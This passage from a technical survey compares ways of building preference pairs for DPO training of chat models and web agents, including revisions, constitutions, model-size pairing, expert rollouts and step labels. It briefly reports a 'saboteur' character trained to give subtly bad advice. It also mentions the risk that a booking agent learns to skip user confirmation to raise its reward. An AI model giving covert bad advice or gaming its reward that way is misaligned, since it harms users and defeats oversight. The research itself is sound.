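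Two answers written separately differ in many ways, and the preference label doesn't show which difference made one better. If one answer is an edit of the other, fewer differences could explain the label. In CLAIR pairs, GPT-4-turbo revises the student's answer, and by one measure the chosen and rejected responses had 43% of their tokens in common. The overlap was 39% for two answers sampled from the student and 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer, so the revisions changed more than the word "revision" suggests.

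The researchers trained the student on each kind of pair and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. They saved 18 versions of the student during each run. These are the changes in its score under ordinary DPO, on two releases of the test:

| How the pairs were made | June 2024: best | June 2024: mean | August 2024: best | August 2024: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
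| GPT-4-turbo revises the student's answer | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| GPT-4-turbo judges two answers from the student | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
| GPT-4-turbo writes a fresh answer | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |

With DPO, CLAIR did no better than ordinary judging, and it did worse on the June questions. It also lengthened responses by an average of 966 characters, compared with 341 for the judged pairs. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points came from a different loss, APO-zero, which separately raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO only widens the gap between them. The "best" figures somewhat overstate every method's performance, because each comes from whichever of 18 versions scored highest on the test.

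The bottom row matters more to a DPO developer. GPT-4-turbo was much stronger than the student, so the labels on its fresh answers must have been right most of the time, yet every saved version of the student was worse than the original. The answers were usable, since SFT on them raised the best June score by 2.45 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that a contrastive loss will exploit any difference between chosen and rejected responses, including differences unrelated to quality.

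Revision is harder for agents than for text. An editor could correct the fare that the travel agent picked in attempt B, but every later page depends on that choice, so someone would have to rerun the website session from that point.

### Answering under written principles

In Constitutional AI, a judge model used written principles to choose the better of two answers. The principles can also be given to the model that writes the chosen answer, which makes the judge unnecessary. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues used this method to give small open models a personality. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. One line for the humorous character begins "I am not afraid to gently tease". A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answer in character, with the constitution as standing instructions. The student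 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) wrote the rejected answer to the same prompt without those instructions.

Some of the prompts came from a general dataset. Others came from a list that Llama 3.3 70B had extended from handwritten examples, each aimed at a statement in the constitution. These targeted prompts greatly reduced the amount of data needed, which makes sense, since a loving assistant and a plain one would answer a question about unit conversion in much the same way. Training used DPO with β = 0.1, a penalty on drift at each token, and a small SFT term on the chosen answers. The SFT term helps keep those answers from losing probability during training.

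To test how well the new character persisted, the researchers had the original model write the first reply in its neutral voice, then asked the trained student to continue. A classifier tried to recognise the character from the continuation. After DPO alone, it scored 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma, where 1 is perfect. Further SFT on 12,000 transcripts in which the student described itself or talked to itself raised these scores to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The contrast pairs had therefore taught most of the character, but the student still returned to the neutral voice fairly often when the conversation already contained neutral text.

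The label in such a pair is correct only in that the chosen answer followed the principles. One of the 11 characters is a saboteur that gives subtly bad advice, and the method builds pairs for it just as well. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4 to 53.9 with the saboteur's constitution. Maiya and colleagues otherwise report little or no effect on capabilities, which is broadly right, although Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA with both benign characters they tested.

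The answers in these pairs also come from different models. GLM wrote every chosen answer and the student wrote every rejected one, so training favors any habit of GLM's that the student lacks, along with the intended character. A developer who wants to train only the character could have one model write both answers, using the constitution only for the chosen one.

### Preferring the larger model

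The simplest rule is to prefer whatever the larger of two models wrote. Geng and colleagues set out to show that this works even when the model being trained can already write better answers than either of them. Their "delta learning hypothesis" is that the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model beyond the level of the better response.

They first removed every response from UltraFeedback that came from a model close to or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B. DPO on the remaining pairs still raised Llama 3.2 3B's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 54.0.

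A toy experiment with Llama 3.2 3B isolates the effect. The model normally writes about 5.9 bold section headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4, as expected from imitation. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Pairs that preferred two headings to three reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both responses left it at 6.1. No training response in the three-over-two run had more than three headings. The model had learned to add headings, and nothing in the pairs set a limit.

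Quality is more complex than the number of headings, so the next test compared whole answers. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on pairs that preferred its own answers to those of the 3B model. Although no chosen answer was better than what it could already write, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the expected direction.

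The main experiment started from the Tülu 3 model as it stood after SFT, with 8 billion parameters, and kept the Tülu 3 prompts. Geng and colleagues threw out the original responses and GPT-4o's ratings. For each of 264,806 prompts, one small model wrote the chosen response and the next size down in the same family wrote the rejected one. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
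|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, labelled by GPT-4o | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best low-compute dataset matched the original Tülu 3 dataset, using about 6% of the computation for generating responses and no judge. GPT-4o rated its chosen responses 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 dataset. The method also worked for another model, OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 when trained on the Qwen pairs and 54.8 when trained on its own judged data.

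The label "weak" does not fit Qwen 2.5 3B on every task. It is level with the student on average but far better at competition mathematics, scoring 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against the student's 31.2, so the student's gain of 11 points on MATH could be ordinary learning from a better source. Gains on benchmarks where the source model scores lower than the student are cleaner evidence. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 64.0, and the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1.5B model scores 66.2, and using its responses as the chosen ones raised the student's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

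GPT-4o picked the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs. Relabelling the other fifth lowered the final average by half a point, which is too little to mean much. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favoured longer responses, and this lowered its score on a chat benchmark that corrects for length. It scored higher on TruthfulQA, 62.4 to 57.7. For this pair of models, using GPT-4o to judge 264,806 pairs did not improve the average over always preferring the larger model's response.

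### How large a difference, and in what

Geng and colleagues then paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 combinations. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the quality gap for each pair was the difference between the two models' average scores. The student improved more as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps added little. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. Pairs with the 1.5B model's responses as the chosen side improved the student less than expected from their gap, presumably because that model is so much weaker than the student.

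Two pairings made the student worse than it was before DPO. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen response and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected one. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that if the rejected response is far better than the student's own work, lowering its probability teaches the student to avoid good answers. Using the two strongest models available to write the pairs would therefore be a mistake for a small student.

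The size rule can also be wrong about one quality while being right on average. Qwen 2.5 3B answers most questions better than the 1.5B version but is easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, the 3B model averages 57.6 and the 1.5B model 71.1. The student's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on these pairs. Training on the Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause. Still, whenever the larger model gave the less safe response, the size rule labeled that response as better, and an average over capability benchmarks would not show the error.

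### Why two bad teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that sorts points by which side of a plane they fall on. Each model is a direction perpendicular to its plane, and the truth is also a direction, written θ*. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, a model's error rate is its angle from θ* divided by 180°. A student that is 80% accurate is therefore 36° from θ*, while teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate are 54° and 72° from it.

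Each teacher labels a point 0 or 1. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. When they disagree, the student moves. Averaged over all points, with the teachers' directions θ_c and θ_r scaled to length one, the movement is proportional to

$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

The component of v along the truth is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate of the two, even if both are bad. The core of the argument is that subtraction removes the low accuracy the teachers share and leaves the direction of improvement.

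The rest of v points sideways, and can do harm if it adds to the student's existing error. Write α_0, α_c and α_r for the cosines of the three angles, and e_0 and e_v for the parts of the student's direction and of v at right angles to the truth. Training helps at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle \;>\; 0$$

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the second term is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs in which one teacher has 70% accuracy and the other 60% will improve a student that has 80% accuracy.

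The improvement that the proof guarantees can be small. If the sideways parts are all exactly perpendicular, moving the student along v raises its accuracy from 80% to at most about 80.2%. If training then never stopped, the student would end up pointing along v itself, and its accuracy would fall to about 57%, below both teachers. The same thing happened in the toy test with the headings, where training followed a correct direction much too far.

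Suppose instead that the two teachers err in the same sideways direction, still perpendicular to the student's error. Most of that error cancels in the subtraction, and the best reachable accuracy is about 87%. This may help explain why two models from one family make a useful pair, since they probably share many faults. But the theorem treats the teachers' errors as random, and models from one family can also differ in systematic ways.

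### Does the chosen response matter more than the gap?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses is secondary, which seems to contradict Geng and colleagues. Both teams started from the same Tülu 3 student model, which makes the disagreement easier to examine.

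Pan and colleagues used a separate reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. On UltraFeedback prompts, they kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied which response was chosen. As the chosen response went from second-worst to best, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares chat answers, rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

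Improving the chosen response in that test also widened the gap, so a further experiment measured the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, and a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

Their theory starts from what DPO converges to if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions π_c and π_r:

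$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this reduces to π_c. The student then copies the distribution of chosen responses, and it would be odd to expect it to do better than them. At the usual β of 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a kind of answer that is 1.2 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gains a factor of about six over a kind that is equally common in both. At the settings that Pan and colleagues used, the formula therefore allows the student to give such answers much more often than they appear among the chosen responses.

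They also prove that DPO will not change the probability of a good response that the dataset never contains. The proof adjusts each response's probability separately, but a neural network cannot do this because the same parameters produce all its responses. The student that wrote 81 headings after seeing at most three shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail in practice.

The experiments conflict much less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues accept that the two responses must differ enough to give a signal, but say that contrast beyond that point adds little. Geng and colleagues found the same plateau. The smallest gap in Pan's controlled test may already be on that plateau, but nobody can check this directly because one team measured quality with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o's ratings on a five-point scale.

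The two teams also averaged scores over different benchmarks. When the chosen responses went from second-lowest to best in quality, Pan's student model gained 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.1 on TruthfulQA, but only 3.4 on MMLU, 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.9 on IFEval. The AlpacaEval gain would add only about one point to an average over 11 benchmarks like Geng's. Improving the chosen responses appears to improve mostly chat quality, as judged by a model.

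The chosen responses don't always set a ceiling on the student's performance. In Geng's results on IFEval and GSM8K, students outperformed the model that wrote their chosen responses. Pan's results are weaker evidence because the student's own answers weren't scored on the same scale as the chosen responses, so we can't tell which were better. Training on even Pan's poorest pairs, in which the second-lowest response was chosen over the lowest, doubled the student's AlpacaEval score from 12.7% to 25.8%. A developer should still avoid taking chosen responses from a model far below the student, and should use better ones if the aim is a more pleasing assistant.

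In CLAIR and character training, the student writes the rejected responses. Pan and colleagues found that if the student keeps writing new ones as it trains, DPO with a small β behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses. Probabilities must sum to one, so pushing down random samples of the student's own output has no effect on average, which leaves only the push towards the chosen response. In their test, the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2. This equivalence requires fresh samples. D'Oosterlinck's student trained for 18 passes against answers it had written at the start, and DPO harmed it with responses that worked well for SFT.

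### The trouble with a single pair of models

The strongest evidence against the size rule comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), which took a preference dataset written by many models and judged by a language model, and rewrote all its responses with one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised the student OLMo 2 1B's average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the rewritten data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs of models, including pairs from the Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Six other students also did worse with data from a Qwen 3 pair than with the original data, and about half of them fell below their starting point.

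Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models gives the answer away. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's responses that have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and p_r the share for the smaller model. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs does not help, because the new pairs will contain the same difference. Overall totals can also miss such differences. If one model uses more headings in mathematics and the other uses more in essays, their totals may match even though headings still reliably predict the label within each subject.

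A varied pool of models, like UltraFeedback's, weakens this clue but does not remove it if better models use more bullet points. Curci and colleagues found that adding more models to the pool, still with size as the only label, recovered part of the loss for most students. So the original dataset's advantage came partly from its variety of models as well as from its judge.

This result does not overturn the Tülu 3 experiment, which used a different student and different pairs. Some of Curci's pairs also resemble the ones that failed for Geng and colleagues. In OLMo 2 32B over 7B, for example, both models are much stronger than the student, which has 1 billion parameters. Their strength can't fully explain the poor results, since Qwen 3 4B over 0.6B did poorly as well. Still, the result means that a developer who saves money by not using a judge should spend some of it on a trial run against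 judged data, or at least use several families of models.

### Adoption in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of the delta learning researchers work, used the method at full scale to build preference data for the reasoning models described in *Olmo 3*. Further SFT on traces from Qwen 3 32B had made those models worse. The developers still used GPT-4.1 as a judge for other data, and Curci and colleagues cite the project as evidence that the size rule and a judge provide complementary signals. They also cite a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that extends single-pair data to the step-by-step reasoning of other models.

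In the 32B reasoning model, the DPO stage raised the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest from 66.2 to 70.7 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, dropped from 83.9 to 80.6. The 7B model gained 5.1 and 7.3 points on the first two tests and lost 2.0 on the third. Reinforcement learning, the next stage, raised the 32B model's IFEval score to 89.0. The team found that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after SFT.

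## When can comparisons replace expert rollouts?

Preference comparisons can replace expert rollouts once the student sometimes succeeds without help. An expert rollout can contain behaviour that the student would never produce, such as going back from the checkout page to choose another fare when a bag fee puts the trip over budget. A comparison only ranks attempts that some model has already made, so if every attempt fails, the preferred one is still a failure, however accurate the judge is.

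Suppose the travel agent completes 1% of its bookings and a developer samples four attempts at each. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Out of 1,000 bookings, about 39 would include a success for the judge to prefer, whereas an expert could supply a correct run for all 1,000. The developer would need 69 attempts per booking for an even chance of at least one success. If the agent completed 20% of its bookings, four attempts would include both a success and a failure 59% of the time.

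These figures assume that all bookings are equally hard. A 1% average could also mean that the agent always completes ten of the 1,000 bookings and never completes the rest. In that case, no amount of sampling produces a pair with one success and one failure for the same booking.

Pairs in which both attempts fail can still be useful. A booking with the right dates but the wrong bag is better than one with the wrong dates, and "The Delta Learning Hypothesis" shows that a student can improve on pairs whose better response is worse than its own work. But the student learns only from the differences between the two attempts in a pair, so if no attempt goes back from the checkout page, it can't learn from these pairs that going back is better.

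### How far DPO can raise a rare success

In the derivation of DPO, the best student's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescaled. Suppose a success has a reward of 1, a failure has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. Each success then gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over each failure. Given enough pairs, a student that succeeded 1% of the time would rise to 99.6%, but one that succeeded once in a billion attempts would rise to only 0.002%.

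Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the limiting case, in which a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. Like Pan and colleagues, they prove that DPO leaves responses outside the pairs unchanged. Real networks don't quite behave this way. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. This spillover probably helps more with rewording a known solution than with finding a new one.

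SFT also trains the student directly to give the chosen answer. In the toy case with three answers, a student could minimise the DPO loss while mostly giving the answer outside the pair. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) uses the same case to contrast DPO with SFT. If the student gives the chosen answer only 20% of the time, its SFT loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61, so SFT would keep making that answer more probable. Zeng and colleagues conclude from the toy case that developers should not use DPO when the pairs cover the possible answers poorly.

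### Demonstrations or AI feedback?

In early 2024, a common recipe for open models was to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then train on GPT-4's preferences. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether imitating GPT-4's answers from the start would be better. They trained base models from several families, including Llama and Mistral, using about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

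One group of student models learned by SFT on a teacher model's answers to all the prompts. The other group learned by SFT on 10% of the prompts and then by DPO on the remaining 90%, with GPT-4 or an early version of Claude as the judge. Each DPO pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, which had worked better than pairing two student answers. AlpacaEval compared each student's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. The same judge labelled the training pairs and graded the test, which should have favoured DPO.

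With GPT-3.5 as the teacher for SFT, adding AI feedback could raise win rates by more than ten points, although Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But SFT on the judge's own answers did as well or better for every base model, and adding DPO after that SFT helped little or not at all. Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback had mostly made up for a weak teacher.

The paper illustrates the cause with a simulated choice among 100 actions. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher gives a higher average reward than preference training on the student's choices, even when the preference labels come from the true reward, because the student rarely samples a very good action. The paper notes that preference training could do better than imitation if the student's samples included actions above the 80th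 percentile.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. If poor samples were holding Llama 7B back, training on pairs with Mistral 7B's better samples should have helped. Its win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%, a gain of about one standard error of the difference. Mistral 7B scored 71.1% with its own samples and 68.5% with Llama's. The base model mattered far more than the source of the samples, though if these pairs followed the main recipe, half the responses came from GPT-3.5 in both cases.

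Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones, but having a language model write an answer can cost less than having it judge two. At Opus 5.5's prices, a 500-token answer costs about one cent, while labeling a pair in both orders costs 2.4 cents.

Later evidence supports expert rollouts when the teacher is much stronger than the student. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that SFT on GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers helped their student, while DPO with those answers as the chosen responses harmed it. This advantage can disappear once the student has learned most of what it can from imitation. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, further SFT on a strong model's traces lowered performance, while DPO raised it.

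Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, compared SFT and DPO on the same teacher's work. They trained teachers in mathematics and Python with reinforcement learning and saved all the attempts from training, 16 per prompt. A program marked each attempt right or wrong. SFT on the saved correct attempts was worse for smaller students than standard distillation, which is SFT on new correct answers from the finished teacher. Many of the saved attempts came from earlier, less capable versions of the teacher.

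DPO on the saved right and wrong attempts improved strong students, but weaker ones collapsed. SFT on prompts the teacher always solved, followed by DPO on prompts it sometimes solved, worked for both. On average, this matched standard distillation and avoided generating 58.3 million tokens of new mathematics answers. In this study, comparisons compensated for weaker demonstrations but did not outperform good ones.

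### Pairing the expert with the student

A developer who already has expert rollouts can use them as chosen responses and let the student supply the rejected ones. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) did this for chat in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, using a method called SPIN. They started from Zephyr's SFT model and had it answer 50,000 prompts from its own SFT data. They used the original answers as the chosen responses and the model's new answers as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, the updated model wrote new rejected answers for the next round.

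SPIN raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds, while further passes of SFT on the full dataset added no more than about 1%. After two rounds, the model scored higher than the version of Zephyr trained on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. The gains shrank with each round, as the theory predicts. In the formula for what DPO converges to, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities becomes the ratio of the demonstrations' distribution to the student's. When the student matches the demonstrations, that ratio is 1 and training stops changing the student. OpenAI's models generated the demonstrations, although the paper describes them as human, so the limit here was roughly GPT-3.5's quality.

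Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, applied the idea to agents and called their method ETO. They first trained Llama 2 7B by SFT on expert runs, then had it attempt the same tasks. Whenever the agent's run and the expert's earned different rewards, they used the two runs as a DPO pair. The average reward rose from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100 on WebShop, the simulated store, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar variations of simulated science experiments. Repeating the process eventually made the agent worse, probably because the expert runs never changed and the agent overfit to them.

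They also tried ETO on WebShop without any expert runs, pairing the untrained agent's better attempts with its worse ones. The average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. SFT on the agent's own successful attempts instead raised it to 48.4, and then adding ETO raised it to 51.2. Expert runs followed by ETO did much better, at 67.4.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) makes comparisons one action at a time. At each point in an expert's run, the student proposes four next actions. The expert's action is the chosen one, and the rejected one is the student's most probable proposal that doesn't amount to the same decision as the expert's. Training never executes the student's actions, so it needs no live website.

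Using the student's most likely mistake as the rejected action changes what DPO learns. Chen and Yuille prove that if the rejected actions are random samples from the student, DPO's first update points in the same direction as SFT's and is β/2 times as large, so these pairs add nothing beyond imitation at the start of training. Choosing the most likely mistake instead makes the update put more weight on errors the student is likely to make.

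They also write each pair in several formats, for example as a line of text in one case and structured data in another, so that the student learns the decision and not its layout. An SFT term stays in the loss throughout. These are the success rates in percent for Qwen3.5-9B on τ-bench retail, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with tools, and on Mind2Web, a test of choosing the next action on a web page:

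| Training | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 35.2 |
| SFT | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT with varied formats | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO (online reinforcement learning) | 40.0 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4 | 64.4 |

On τ-bench, the scores of Agentic-DPO and GRPO are too close to separate, since their standard deviations across three runs are 3.5 and 2.5 points. But an Agentic-DPO training step takes 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a step of GRPO, which has to run new conversations, takes 13.6 times as long. ETO's result varied by 11.8 points between runs. The varied formats explain about a tenth of the gain over SFT on τ-bench and about a third on Mind2Web. They mattered more on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, where they raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score from 57.1% to 83.4% under SFT alone. Adding the comparisons then raised the score to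 90.9%.

Agentic-DPO has two weaknesses that a judge could partly fix. It trains the student only on situations from the expert's runs, so the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. It also treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. If the expert sorts flights by price and the student filters them by price, the student learns to avoid a good action.

*FinTrace* (2026), a study of agents that use financial tools, uses Claude to check preference labels. An agent trained by SFT answers questions using live data, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each run with a reference run, with the two in random order. A pair enters the DPO dataset only if Claude prefers the reference. This removes ties and false labels, but it also discards the runs in which the agent did better than the reference. Because the chosen run always comes from the reference set, the agent can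 still learn irrelevant habits from whatever produced that set.

### Comparing whole runs or single steps

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions. If a_t is the action at step t and s_t is everything the agent has seen by then, the logarithm of the probability of a run τ is

$$\log \pi(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

DPO subtracts the rejected run's log-ratio from the chosen run's. If chosen attempt A and rejected attempt B begin with identical actions on identical pages, the terms for those actions cancel and DPO doesn't train on them. Once the attempts diverge, DPO pushes up the probability of every action in A and pushes down the probability of every action in B, including correctly entered passenger names. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where routine turns add noise but no useful signal to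 the update.

*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often whole-run labels contradict each other by combining a web agent's runs into a tree in which matching page states share a node. Labels conflict when, for example, the same click counts as correct in a successful run and incorrect in a failed one. The share of labels that conflicted was 38.7% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, and 27.0% on C-WebShop, a set of 50 shopping tasks.

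They tested the effect with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single examples marked good or bad. With whole-run labels, the agent completed 27.1% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, barely more than the 26.8% before training. With step labels from the tree, it completed 34.4%. On C-WebShop, step labels raised the rate from 72.9% to 77.6%, a difference of about two tasks. These results may overstate how much whole-run labels hurt DPO, because KTO doesn't compare runs directly, so the steps they share don't cancel out.

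Song and colleagues found the opposite in ETO. On WebShop, whole-run pairs scored 67.4 and a mixture of run and step pairs scored 64.3. Step pairs alone scored 8.3 with the same settings and 62.8 with gentler ones. To label a step, they let the agent choose one action partway through an expert's run and judged it by the final reward, which also depends on everything after it. They suspect that these inaccurate labels caused the instability. Agentic-DPO used an expert's action as the label, and its step pairs worked much better than ETO's, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

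A language model judge can label steps too, but it needs to see what happened next. Attempt B's $540 fare looks better than attempt A's $580 fare until B's $75 bag fee appears at checkout, so a judge that sees only the results page would prefer the wrong action. Even with the whole run, it is unclear which step was the mistake, because the agent could still have gone back when the $615 total appeared. A developer could give Claude both complete runs and ask for the first decision that made success unlikely. To turn the answer into a preference pair, someone still has to sample a better action at that point.

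Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends building step pairs from a checker that passes or fails each action. If two runs reach the same page with the same goal and only one sets a priority field correctly, the correct action is chosen and the other is rejected. This isolates the decision well, but the runs must reach matching pages, which may be rare on a travel site where fares keep changing. Verma says pairing whole runs lowers the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points and attributes the figure to TGPO. But that figure comes from comparing TGPO with a DPO baseline that already used step labels. TGPO differed from that baseline by giving more weight to decisions with larger reward gaps.

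Several recent methods use both whole-run and step comparisons, or something in between. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) describes whole-run comparisons as coarse but stable and step comparisons as focused but noisy. It adds a middle level that compares groups of related actions, such as those needed for one subtask. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trains on whole-run pairs together with pairs made by forcing an agent to use a skill in one continuation and skip it in another. For the forced pairs, only the first few turns after the continuations split count towards the loss. *When and What to Teach* (2026) uses pairs in which a trimmed section of a teacher's run is the preferred response and a trimmed section of the student's run is the rejected one. It averages the log-probability over turns so that a longer section doesn't dominate.

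### Training on Claude's recorded runs

Claude can also act as the expert. The developer then records its runs and converts them into training data. Verma's rule is that these recordings are suitable for SFT and, when paired with another attempt, for DPO, but not for on-policy reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO learn from fixed examples, whoever produced them. Methods such as GRPO divide the current student's probability of an action by its probability under the version of the student that generated the attempt. That ratio loses its intended meaning if Claude generated the attempt.

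Even if Claude's runs are suitable for DPO, they are not good chosen responses for every student. Runs very unlike anything the student would produce could cause it to collapse, as teacher attempts did with weak students in Tiwari's experiments. Whether Anthropic permits the training is a separate question.

Verma describes three steps for converting a recording:

1. **Rewrite the conversation in the student's format.** Claude and the student divide text into tokens differently and mark the turns of a conversation differently. Without this step, the student trains on a layout that it will never see in use.
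2. **Translate the tool calls.** The names of the tools, the structure of their arguments and the markers around each call all have to match what the student's software expects.
3. **Mark who produced each part.** The SFT loss should cover Claude's reasoning, tool calls and final answers. It should leave out user messages, web pages and tool results. A travel agent trained to predict web pages may learn to invent a fare instead of looking one up.

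The third step can fail without any obvious sign. Verma reports that the standard conversation template for Qwen3.5 lacks the markers that a popular training library uses to find the assistant's text. Depending on its version, the library either stops with an error or trains on no tokens, and in the second case the loss curve can still look plausible. Before training, a developer should check that some tokens count towards the loss and read through one converted example. The developer must also remove personal data from the recordings at this stage.

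### Why SFT usually comes first

Most of these methods start with SFT and then train on preferences. SFT improves the student's attempts, which makes later comparisons more useful. In the travel example, with four attempts per booking, raising the success rate from 1% to 20% increases the share of bookings with at least one successful attempt from about 4% to 59%.

SFT also teaches the form of a valid answer. When Chen and Yuille removed the initial SFT stage, accuracy on StableToolBench fell to 0.0% for both models they tested, because the software could not parse any of the actions. ETO failed less severely without expert runs, dropping from 17.9 to 12.5. Zephyr also could not learn to hold a conversation from DPO alone.

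Another reason to run SFT first is how DPO starts. The student and the reference model are identical at the first step, so the margin is zero however unlikely the chosen response is. Tiwari and colleagues argue that if both responses are very improbable, early updates can make the log-ratios so large that learning stalls before the student can properly tell the responses apart. Initial SFT makes the chosen responses more probable before DPO begins. The students that needed SFT most were those that gave the chosen responses the lowest probability, so a developer can measure that probability first and skip SFT if it is already high.

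The first stage, SFT, can use a small share of the expert data. Sharma and colleagues found that SFT on 10% of their prompts, or about 4,600 demonstrations, gave Llama 7B nearly all the benefit of SFT on the full set. On StableToolBench, Agentic-DPO with a quarter of the expert runs matched SFT with all of them when both used varied formats. These results favour buying a small, varied set of rollouts first if a developer's budget for experts is limited, and spending the rest on comparisons.

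Verma puts any reinforcement learning after preference training. An agent rewarded for finishing bookings may learn to skip a confirmation step if that raises its completion rate, so it helps to train a preference for asking the user to confirm before booking.

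## How often does a model's label match the oracle's?

How often a judge agrees with the oracle depends mostly on the task. A strong model picks the correct answer in about nine out of ten pairs on factual or mathematical questions, but most models do no better than guessing when choosing between AI safety research proposals. The rate also depends on which pairs the researchers tested and who labelled them, so a figure such as "80% agreement" is hard to interpret without these details.

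### What a raw rate hides

A judge that picks at random matches the oracle on half of all pairs, so 75% agreement is only halfway from guessing to perfection. Cohen's kappa makes this adjustment. If a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

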